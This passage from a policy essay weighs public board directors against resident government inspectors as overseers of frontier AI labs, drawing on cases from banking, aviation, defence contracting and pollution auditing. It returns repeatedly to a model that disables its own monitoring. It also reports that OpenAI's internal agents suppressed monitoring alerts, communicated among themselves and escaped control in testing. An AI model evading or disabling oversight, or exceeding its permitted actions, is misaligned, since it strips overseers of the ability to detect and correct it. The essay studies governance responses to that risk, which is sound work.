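The European Commission has a clearer legal basis. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it has serious concerns, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which would discourage refusal much more than a penalty of $1 million a day.

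The Commission's main leverage is access to European customers. Its authority is much less certain over an unreleased model that an American lab uses only for its own research, because the Act largely applies to models that developers place on the EU market and exempts research before then. In the training run example, the Commission might eventually learn that the lab had continued without working monitoring and hold up the model in Europe, but it would have difficulty stopping the run itself.

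US state laws offer less immediate leverage. The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 could add an outside check on whether a lab follows its framework. If a lab had promised in its framework to pause training whenever monitoring failed, an auditor could report that it had broken the promise, but by then the run would probably be over. The prospect of that report might still influence managers when they make the decision, particularly if they would have to explain the breach to customers or a court.

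The FRONTIER Act would move these frontier safety rules to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Inspectors could then be backed by a national agency with an emergency power. But the public could end up with less protection if Congress replaced state enforcement and then failed to fund the new federal office.

### Does a director act before an inspector?

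Supporters of public directors can reply that a board helps make decisions, while a regulator acts afterwards. That was true of the Fable 5 order, which the government issued after the model was on the market, but the GPT-5.6 request came before the release.

The reply is weaker still when an agency supervises a lab continuously. If a training run needed a licence, the agency could set conditions before it began, including what the lab must do if monitoring failed. An inspector who learned of the failed test could then call the agency before managers decided, while the public director might still be waiting for the next board meeting. The inspector would therefore be able to act before the director on most decisions about training and internal use, provided the statute covered them. Executive Order 14409's voluntary tests are narrower, covering models' cyber abilities shortly before developers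 share the models with outside partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even this limited system could have gaps if major developers decline to participate.

There may also be fewer distinct decisions for a board to vote on. Ball argues that future models could change weekly, daily or continuously as they learn, and that labs will use many of them internally without releasing them. He concludes that oversight should cover the lab as a whole, although he would rather the government license private auditors to do it than send its own staff. If his forecast is right, a director who waits for a vote on releasing a particular model could miss most of what matters.

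Directors do have an earlier say over the lab's general direction. The board may approve the budget for computing power months before a run begins, adopt the safety framework, and decide who can stop training. A public director who persuaded the board in January to require a pause whenever monitoring failed could affect every run that year. An inspector could object to a weak rule but would have trouble changing it unless it broke the law.

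A board can also act on less evidence. An agency that orders a pause may have to convince a judge that severe harm is close, which is hard when the only evidence is one ambiguous test. Five directors can pause the run because they are uneasy and want another week to investigate. The public director would need to persuade only four colleagues, but a pause is still unlikely if each starts out 90% likely to back management.

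## Which overseer is more likely to be captured or co-opted?

A lab has little reason to win over an overseer who cannot affect its decisions. Suppose a week's pause in a training run would cost it $50 million. If one in four of an inspector's calls for a pause leads to an agency order, each call costs the lab $12.5 million on average. If a public director's vote decides the matter once in 200 times, each vote costs the lab $250,000 on average. The lab would then gain 50 times as much from making the inspector more lenient as from doing the same with the director. The gap nearly closes if the director can persuade the board to pause one time in five.

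The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* similarly argues that, in banking, the growth of federal regulatory power will make capture worse. This is a real drawback of giving an inspector strong powers, but an overseer too weak to be worth capturing would not protect the public either.

The most obvious way for a lab to win over an inspector is the prospect of a job, even if the lab never offers one. An inspector who earns $200,000 and works beside engineers who earn several times as much may think about applying one day, and may soften a report to avoid making enemies. Wills thinks AI supervisors would be especially at risk because labs have much more technical expertise, as well as more money.

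Daily contact with lab staff can capture inspectors gradually. Inspectors often come to like or admire these people, and they depend on them to explain how the systems work. An engineer who trusts an inspector might mention a strange test result over lunch. The inspector then has to decide whether to write it up and risk hearing nothing from that engineer again.

A public director might spend only a dozen days a year with the company, which leaves less time to absorb its outlook. But large American companies usually pay directors partly in stock. If a public director held $1 million of a lab's stock and a delayed release cut the share price by 10%, voting for the delay would cost the director $100,000. Directors also have to keep working with the people they vote against. *Keeping Directors in Line* (Westphal and Khanna, 2003) surveyed directors of large American companies and found that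 those who had backed limits on a chief executive's power often got a colder reception from other directors afterwards, and were then less likely to back such limits again.

Co-optation is a bigger danger for directors than for inspectors because directors take part in the lab's decisions. Suppose the public director accepts managers' assurances in March and votes to continue training the model that switched off its own monitoring. In June, the finished model does the same thing while working inside the company. To call for its withdrawal, the director would have to admit that the March vote was a mistake, perhaps while stockholders were preparing to sue the whole board. The lab could also tell the public that the government's director had agreed to continue. An inspector who had only reported the problem in March would have no vote to defend, although one who had signed a form approving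 the run would be in a similar position to the director.

Public directors have one advantage over ordinary ones because a lab's chief executive would not choose them. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that when more of a company's directors had joined after its chief executive took office, the chief executive was paid more and the job depended less on performance. They suggest that directors feel loyal to a chief executive who had a say in choosing them. The finding is a correlation, however, and strong chief executives may both keep their jobs and attract friendly directors.

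### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim why its supervisors had failed to catch the approaching financial crisis. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, interviewed dozens of employees for a confidential report, which became public in 2011, according to ProPublica.

Beim concluded that the supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers weakened findings by seeking consensus. Some of the staff stationed at banks acted as gatekeepers and protected the banks from other supervisors. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to delete that remark, and he refused. The employees' accounts are more credible because they were criticising their own institution in a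 report they expected to stay secret, though they may have exaggerated in hindsight how clearly they saw the disaster coming.

Beim thought part of the deference came from a natural wish to get along with people one sees every day. He recommended hiring examiners who would speak up, even if some of them were disruptive. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in compliance, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. It dismissed her seven months later, by which time she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

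Some of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012. The Spanish bank Santander had to hold more capital, so it paid Goldman a fee to hold some of its shares in a Brazilian subsidiary for a few years. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed the terms and wait for it to say it had no objection. A Goldman executive told the team that the clause was only for the company's benefit, and the team did not press the point. One examiner later worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from telling the team about such deals in future, although the law required Goldman to answer whatever the examiners asked.

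Deference explains only part of this. Silva disliked the deal but had no clear legal ground for stopping it, and the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers the institution did not have.

Segarra's dismissal followed a dispute over whether Goldman had a policy on conflicts of interest. She had concluded that it had no company-wide policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. She and another examiner who was present say that specialists at the other large banks had agreed with her. Silva pointed to a section of Goldman's code of conduct and urged her to say that the company had a policy that needed improvement. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. Silva dismissed her a week later.

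The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra purely for her performance, and some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. Goldman says she was wrong about the policy. Two compliance experts who read the code for ProPublica thought it fell short of the guidance. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, and did not decide who was right.

Her recordings show that pressure on a resident inspector can come from her own agency, but they cover only one team at one bank, so they cannot show how common such pressure was. An inspector at an AI lab might turn down every job offer and avoid socializing with the lab's staff, yet her superiors might still block a finding before it reaches the officials who can issue an order.

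### Moving examiners out, or moving them around

In 2013 a team of international regulators reviewed the OCC, the other main supervisor of large American banks, and recommended pulling resident examiners out of the biggest banks, American Banker reported. The reviewers worried that examiners could grow stale and too familiar with a bank's middle managers. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, planned to leave a few examiners at each bank and move the rest to regional teams that would study risks across several banks, according to Financial Advisor.

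The OCC never finished moving its examiners out of the banks. In 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker, took over the agency and cancelled the plan in his second week, calling it impractical, American Banker reported. PYMNTS's *Otting Reverses Policy And Lets Bank Examiners Stay* gives the cost of separate offices as the reason. Senate Democrats objected that examiners who stayed would sympathise with the executives they were supposed to police, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Watchdog's Reversal on Bank Oversight Ripped by Democrats*.

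Otting said the OCC had other protections, including regular rotation of examiners between banks. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the rotation policy covered only managers, who made up 23.2% of the staff in large-bank supervision. The other examiners worked under a union agreement that did not include it. Among the managers, the examiner in charge of a large bank had to move to another bank every five years. The leaders of smaller teams had to change jobs every ten years, but they could do so by taking up a new subject at the same bank.

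The OCC also made it hard to check for capture afterwards. Examiners had to delete drafts of important documents and did not have to record the discussions that led them to drop a finding. If a manager weakened a finding after a call from the bank, a later reviewer might see only the final version. To judge the overall risk of capture, the OCC tracked only the tone of its press coverage and whether managers had rotated on time.

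GAO made nine recommendations, and the OCC disagreed with five. The OCC argued that recording every internal discussion would leave examiners less time for supervision. But by late 2022 it was requiring examiners to explain why a proposed finding had not reached the bank. According to GAO, the OCC has carried out seven of the recommendations. When GAO last reported on the matter, the OCC was not checking for conflicts of interest as it assigned staff. It also still does not track examiners' informal suggestions to banks. Some bankers may earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings, so an examiner could do them a favour by turning a finding into a suggestion.

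GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve Board had not finished its system for managing agency-wide risks, including capture. The Federal Reserve replied that it was already managing that risk effectively, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. GAO looked for gaps in the defences of both the OCC and the Federal Reserve, but its reports do not establish how often a bank got a better result because an examiner was captured.

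### What happens when examiners leave

Some inspectors look for work at the companies they inspect. In 2010 the Interior Department's Inspector General reported that an inspector of offshore oil platforms had carried out four inspections of one company's platforms while negotiating a job there. In another case, a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from a friend still at the Fed. Goldman agreed in 2015 to pay New York's banking regulator $50 million over the leak.

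Bank regulators have kept poor records of where their departing employees go to work. From 2015 to 2017, 610 people left the OCC for reasons other than retirement, and only 155 filled in its exit survey. About 65% of those who did had gone to the private sector. The OCC is supposed to review an examiner's recent work when the examiner joins a bank they have just examined. GAO found three cases where the OCC may have needed to do this but didn't, including an examiner who joined a bank seven months after taking part in a review of it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no process for recording where departing employees went next, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

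In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of banking regulators from their published CVs and found that more left for industry when enforcement was intense. This does not support the simplest account of capture, in which banks reward lenient examiners with jobs, because more regulators should then have left when enforcement was light. Banks in trouble with their regulators apparently want to hire people who understand the rules.

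Officials may also prefer complicated rules because they can later sell their knowledge of them, a temptation the economists call regulatory schooling. An AI inspector could, for example, insist on an elaborate test that only a few former inspectors knew how to run. The study tracked large flows of workers, so it cannot rule out favours by individuals.

In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi measured leniency directly by comparing how state and federal examiners rated the same American banks. They could do this because state and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule set in advance. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient.

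The economists found no sign that the hope of industry jobs explained the difference. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some of their agencies had fewer resources. An examiner may go easy on a bank because closing it would hurt the town. Officials overseeing an AI lab could similarly go easy on it if they believed that a delay would let China take the lead, and a ban on industry jobs would not prevent that. A second set of inspectors with different loyalties, examining the same lab, would be more useful.

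### When the company supplies its own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers check some designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected its own, and they reported to Boeing managers. These engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA's own staff did, and the FAA would have needed many more people to do the work itself.

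It also put those engineers in a difficult position. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in the House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020), 39% of the employees who responded reported experiencing undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's new flight-control software activated by mistake, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Several employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The software contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in choosing these employees and forbade managers to interfere with their work.

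Boeing's engineers had expertise and access but lacked an employer who wanted them to report bad news. Embedded evaluators at AI labs are more independent because they work for other organisations. However, a lab that chooses and pays its evaluator, as Anthropic does with Accenture, recreates part of the problem.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to choose and pay a private company to measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative.

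The experiment, run with the regulator, covered 473 plants and placed about half of them, chosen at random, in a new system. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent staff then revisited some of the plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

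Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had recorded many of these plants as just below the limit. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as within the limits.

The plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator could punish serious violations once it had honest figures. Honest audits of AI labs might change much less if no agency could act on them.

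The economists introduced all the changes together, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It is also easier to measure dust from a chimney twice than to judge twice whether a model would deceive its developers. But an outsider can rerun a recorded test, or check again whether monitoring was on. Suppose a second team reruns one in five of an evaluator's tests, chosen at random. An evaluator who had falsified ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rerun:

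1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The natural lesson is to make AI labs pay into a common fund and let a public body assign their evaluators. Fully random assignment would be hard because only a few organisations have the skills, and some already work with particular labs. The public body could instead give each evaluator a fixed term at a lab, then have a different evaluator repeat part of the work. The same fund could pay a public director a flat salary, with no stock.

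Government inspectors are paid by their agency, but the agency can still be timid if its budget depends on the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions, was funded by fees from those institutions. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of its revenue before collapsing in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. A large institution could also switch regulators by changing its charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the thrift office in 2007. Congress abolished the office after the crisis. If six labs paid equal fees to one AI agency, each would supply about 17% of its income, but the agency would have less to fear if no lab could take its money elsewhere. Letting labs choose among competing private verifiers would bring that danger back.

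### When the government profits from a release

Overseers can also be too loyal to a government that wants the wrong thing. At OpenAI's March valuation, a delay that cut the company's value by 10% would cost a government with a 5% stake about $4.3 billion on paper. With half the stock, as in the Sanders bill, the loss would be $42.6 billion. Inspectors wouldn't lose that money themselves, but their superiors would have to explain the loss. If the shares paid dividends to the public, voters might not welcome a delay either.

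It would be a crime for a company to give stock to its inspector, but giving stock to the inspector's government can be legal, and it creates a weaker version of the same incentive. An investor in Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a political move to gain favour with the administration. By then, the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel had risen in value by nearly 400%, so officials have a recent example of how much such a stake can earn.

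Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned that a government with shares in AI companies might become less willing to enforce rules that would reduce their value, according to Latitude Media. The conflict would reach beyond safety decisions, because federal regulators also help decide how quickly AI companies' data centres can connect to the grid and who pays for the new power lines. As a shareholder, the government would gain if connections were fast and other customers paid for the lines.

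President Trump's preferred approach, which he described as a voluntary, passive stake without board seats or votes, would give the government a reason to favour the companies but no new way to restrain them. Under the Sanders bill, the public's representatives could vote for safety even when it cost the government money, and would have a legal duty to do so. But they would still answer to a commission that holds stock that loses value when they vote for a delay.

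The United States has separated such roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided it in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to the NRC. The agency that employed the offshore inspector who was negotiating a job also collected the government's oil and gas royalties. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the Interior Department split up the agency to separate safety regulation from royalty collection. Congress could do the same with AI by putting any public shares in a fund that has no contact with the inspectors. That would protect the inspectors from direct pressure by the fund's managers, but a president who oversees both could still want the shares to go up.

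An administration could also use an insider for political ends. A president might want to know what a critic's company was training, delay a rival's release, or press a lab to change how its model answers questions about an election. This is plausible, since Trump has already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, during a year of friction with the company. A public director who owed the job to the president could pass on secrets or raise the president's wishes at a board meeting, but the other directors could refuse to follow them. Inspectors would be civil servants, so a president would find it harder to choose them individually. But if the president controlled their agency, it could demand far more information than a director could and back its requests with legal orders.

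Fixed terms help only if the president respects them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended and without giving a reason. A law could add some protection by limiting inspectors' questions to safety decisions, requiring written reasons for every order, and making the agency publish its contacts with the White House about particular labs.

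### Which role is more exposed?

Inspectors are more exposed to ordinary capture than government directors because they spend more time at the lab, need more help from its staff and are more likely to want a job there. Their greater leverage also gives the lab more reason to win them over. But an inspector is one of several people looking at the same company. If each of two inspectors independently had a 20% chance of being captured, the chance that both would be is 4%. The agency can also compare their findings with those from other labs and replace an inspector who never finds anything. Segarra's case shows that this protection is limited, because inspectors who work under the same managers are not independent of one another.

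Public directors are more exposed to co-optation than resident inspectors, and co-optation is harder to correct in their case. A public director has to take part in the board's decisions and so shares some responsibility for them. Outsiders cannot read the minutes and may have nobody to compare the director with, so they cannot easily tell whether a director who says little is captured, badly informed or quietly effective. Fannie Mae's presidential appointees raised no known alarm about its accounts, and even in hindsight it is hard to tell whether the reason was loyalty to managers or ignorance.

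The main safeguards work for both roles, but most of them cost some expertise.

| Safeguard | For an inspector | For a public director | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Move to another lab after about five years | One long term, with no reappointment | The overseer leaves just as he or she knows the lab well |
| Cooling-off period | No work for an inspected lab for a set time | No job, contract or stock from the lab for a set time | Some good candidates refuse the post |
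| Cross-lab review | Another team examines the same question at several labs | Difficult, because directors must keep each lab's secrets | Specialists spend less time on any one lab |
| Publication | The agency publishes findings and the lab's replies | The director publishes a yearly statement and any dissents | Staff may speak less freely |
| Central pay | Already usual | A flat salary from a public fund | Small, if the salary is high enough |

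A cooling-off period would deter many engineers from joining the agency. If an engineer earns $200,000 there and could earn $800,000 at a lab, a two-year ban on working for labs would cost that engineer $1.2 million. The government could keep paying former inspectors their salary during the ban. If the agency had 125 inspectors and 15% left each year, this would cost about $7.5 million a year. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, but it would cover only a third of what each leaver lost by staying away from the labs. A shorter ban that applied only to the lab an inspector had overseen would deter fewer people than a ban on the whole industry.

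Rotation has a similar drawback. An inspector may need a year to learn a lab's systems, so a five-year term would leave four years of informed work and a two-year term only one. Rotating half the team at a time would let experienced inspectors train the newcomers. Wills suggests other measures that keep experienced inspectors in place, such as appointing someone to argue the opposite case or having a second agency supervise the same company.

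Giving inspectors less discretion reduces the opportunity for favours, but it can also waste their knowledge. The economists who ran the Gujarat audit experiment also had the regulator make extra inspections at randomly chosen plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that these did little to reduce pollution, because officials already knew which plants were probably the worst. It estimates that the inspections officials chose themselves cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. An AI agency could let its residents decide where to look most of the time and have another team make random checks to find what the residents were leaving out.

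## Can inspectors and board seats be combined?

American governments already combine inside access, board seats and duties to the state at some companies, mostly those that are foreign-owned or have broken the law. These arrangements show what a combined system for AI labs might look like and where it could fail.

### Foreign-owned defence contractors

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms company, does classified work for the U.S. military. A federal regulation, 32 CFR 117.11, requires foreign-owned contractors to accept limits on their owners' control, to keep those owners from getting classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) agrees on the limits with each company and checks that the company follows them.

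Under a special security agreement, such as the one BAE Systems, Inc. has, the foreign owner keeps some seats on the American company's board, but outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives. The outside directors are U.S. citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and DCSA must approve each one. A proxy agreement is stricter. The owner hands its votes to approved U.S. citizens, usually three, who control the company and need the owner's consent only for a few large steps, such as a merger or bankruptcy.

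In both cases the board must have a permanent government security committee, made up of the outside directors or proxy holders and any executives on the board who hold clearances. The committee oversees how the company protects classified information. Each year its chair sends DCSA a compliance report, and DCSA meets the committee at least once to discuss how well the arrangement is working. DCSA staff also carry out security reviews at the company.

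The company pays its outside directors, and they owe it the usual fiduciary duty. But they also promise the government to keep secrets from the foreign owner and report violations to DCSA. These duties seldom conflict, because a contractor that loses its clearance also loses its classified work. A public director at an AI lab would face harder choices, since pausing a training run could be good for the public but bad for the company. It is also easier to establish that a foreign owner obtained a document than to decide whether a half-trained model is too dangerous to keep training.

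GAO examined the system in 2005, when DCSA was still the Defense Security Service, and concluded that the agency could not ensure its oversight was sufficient. The agency did not know how many contractors were operating under such agreements or how well they were complying overall. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protective measure was in place. Field staff told GAO they lacked the training to understand complex ownership structures. In 2018, GAO reported that the agency had failed to review about 60% of all cleared facilities, including American-owned ones, in fiscal year 2016.

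Neither audit measured how many leaks the outside directors prevented. But if DCSA does not visit, it has to rely largely on what the committee reports.

### Security directors and foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can allow a foreign purchase of an American company if the parties agree to security conditions. Some agreements require a government-approved security director who reports to the government on compliance. Others require a third-party monitor. The company usually pays the monitor, but the agencies approve the monitor and receive its reports.

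In 2024, the Treasury described an $8.5 million penalty against an unnamed company whose majority stockholders had arranged the removal of all its independent directors. This left the company with no security director and a security committee that could not function. The same year, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly. GAO also found that year that CFIUS still had no documented process for making timely enforcement decisions.

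The first case shows a risk of relying on a lab's safety committee. If stockholders or managers can empty the committee, they can do so just when its members become inconvenient. A statute could bar the lab from removing a member without the regulator's consent and require that findings go straight to the regulator whenever the committee lacks a quorum.

### The monitor at HSBC

Prosecutors sometimes agree to hold back criminal charges against a company if it accepts an independent monitor. HSBC, a British bank, made such an agreement with the U.S. Justice Department in December 2012 after admitting that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money. It paid about $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor, Michael Cherkasky, for five years.

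The monitor could examine records, interview employees and recommend changes. These agreements usually require a company to carry out each recommendation by a deadline, or to object in writing and propose another way to reach the same goal. If the monitor and the company still disagree, prosecutors can treat the company's refusal as evidence that it has broken the agreement.

In 2015, prosecutors told the court that the monitor thought HSBC was improving too slowly and that some of its American managers had resisted an unfavourable internal audit. The monitor could not dismiss those managers or impose a fine. Only prosecutors could punish the bank, chiefly by reviving the charges, and they did not. A judge ordered the release of a redacted version of the monitor's report, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. The agreement ended that December, and the government dropped the charges.

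HSBC spent heavily on better controls, so the monitor may have had considerable influence. But the threat of prosecution behind him was hard to carry out. A 2016 report by House committee staff found that Justice Department leaders had overruled a recommendation to prosecute HSBC in 2012, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. An AI regulator whose only sanction was to close a lab might hesitate in the same way, so it would also need smaller sanctions, such as a three-day pause.

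### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI already has a board committee with safety powers that state officials helped to secure. In 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object to its restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

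Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee oversees the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards and halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security.

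Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot be a director of the for-profit company. He may observe all its board and committee meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly see, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security. He has no vote on the company's board, but he leads a committee that can overrule it, which gives him much more power than a board observer normally has.

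It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. Its power to halt a release would not cover training, and its wider approval right depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum defines safety and security issues to include all the committee's actions and decisions. This protects the committee once it takes up a question, but doesn't specify which failed tests engineers should send to it.

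The attorneys general gave themselves a much smaller role. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The office must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move out of the state. It must also get advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. But the memorandum sets no notice period for a dangerous test result, a large training run or a release.

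California can choose outside experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review any change that requires 21 days' notice. A legislature could fund safety inspectors the same way. Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

### The committee's first year

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence that a board can influence releases than anything in the record of government-appointed directors, although nobody has published which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

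The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. OpenAI had seen its agents communicating in May and June, but no public record shows whether anyone told the committee before the attack. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The Foundation could probably fix the lack of staff itself, because the memorandum entitles it to the staff and technology it reasonably needs from the company, and its board settles any disagreement about what that means.

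That board has mostly the same members as the company's board. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for a second such director. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page, two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board. The other nine would have to demand resources from a company they also direct. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered its questions about how the Foundation would stay independent.

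### California's lawsuit

California had left safety decisions partly to the OpenAI Foundation. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, obstructing the state's investigation, and creating a public nuisance (a condition that endangers or disturbs a whole community). OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

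OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found. The company said it had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, a year of quarterly meetings did not give the state a usable record of OpenAI's accidents. A resident inspector with access to the incident tracker could have counted the accidents without asking managers. The example of a model that disables its own monitoring is also no longer only hypothetical. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

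The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money it gained unfairly. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would come to:

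80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum would be very little to OpenAI. The state could try to count violations differently, for instance by counting each misleading statement separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than the fines, but someone would have to check that OpenAI obeyed it. Lawsuits are also slow. California filed this one four months after the attack, and it has not yet gone to trial.

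### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026 has four layers of oversight, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

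The last two layers are valuable together because an auditor who reports to a board committee does not have to rely on managers to pass on bad news, and the directors cannot easily say they never heard it. The accord also covers training, so the auditor could examine the monitoring failure in the earlier example long before a release.

However, the accord gives regulators no role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The quoted text sets no deadline for fixing a problem and does not say who should act if a committee ignores one. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

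### A combined design

Congress could build on the accord by replacing the company's chosen auditor with statutory inspectors whose findings could lead to a legal order. An inspector's serious findings would go to the regulator and the board's safety committee at the same time. Managers would get a copy and could correct mistakes, but they could not delay or rewrite the findings. The committee would have to answer in writing by a deadline, as HSBC had to answer its monitor. If the inspector thought the answer was inadequate, the finding would go to a named official at the regulator who could order a pause.

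The model that switched off its own monitoring would be an urgent case:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The inspector reads the report of the failed test and asks for the logs |
| Tuesday, noon | After rerunning the test, the inspector sends a finding to the agency and the committee |
| Wednesday, noon | The lab must have working monitoring that the model cannot reach, or pause the run |
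| Thursday, noon | The committee must accept the finding, reject it with reasons, or propose another remedy |
| Friday, noon | The official closes the finding or issues an order, with written reasons |

Suppose the committee replies on Thursday that the test was unrealistic and the run should continue. The inspector's colleagues have seen a similar failure at another lab, so the official orders a pause until the developer has repeated the test under better conditions. The developer could ask a court to lift the order. The order would come three days after the finding, compared with an average wait of 45 days for the next quarterly board meeting.

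The Wednesday step matters because the lab could otherwise use the deadlines to keep training. If the official missed Friday's deadline, the monitoring requirement could stay in force for up to two weeks, so that the agency's delay would neither free the lab from the requirement nor stop the run indefinitely.

Less urgent findings could have a 30-day deadline, and the smallest should never reach the committee. Silicon Valley Bank's directors often treated supervisory findings as paperwork, and a lab's directors would probably do the same if they had to sign 50 answers a month.

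An inspector also needs a standard to judge the lab against. A law could enforce each lab's own safety framework, but then labs would have a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain argues that the new framework is weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework and mostly covers models released outside the company. The statute should therefore set a few requirements itself, such as working monitoring systems during training.

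### What a director or observer would add

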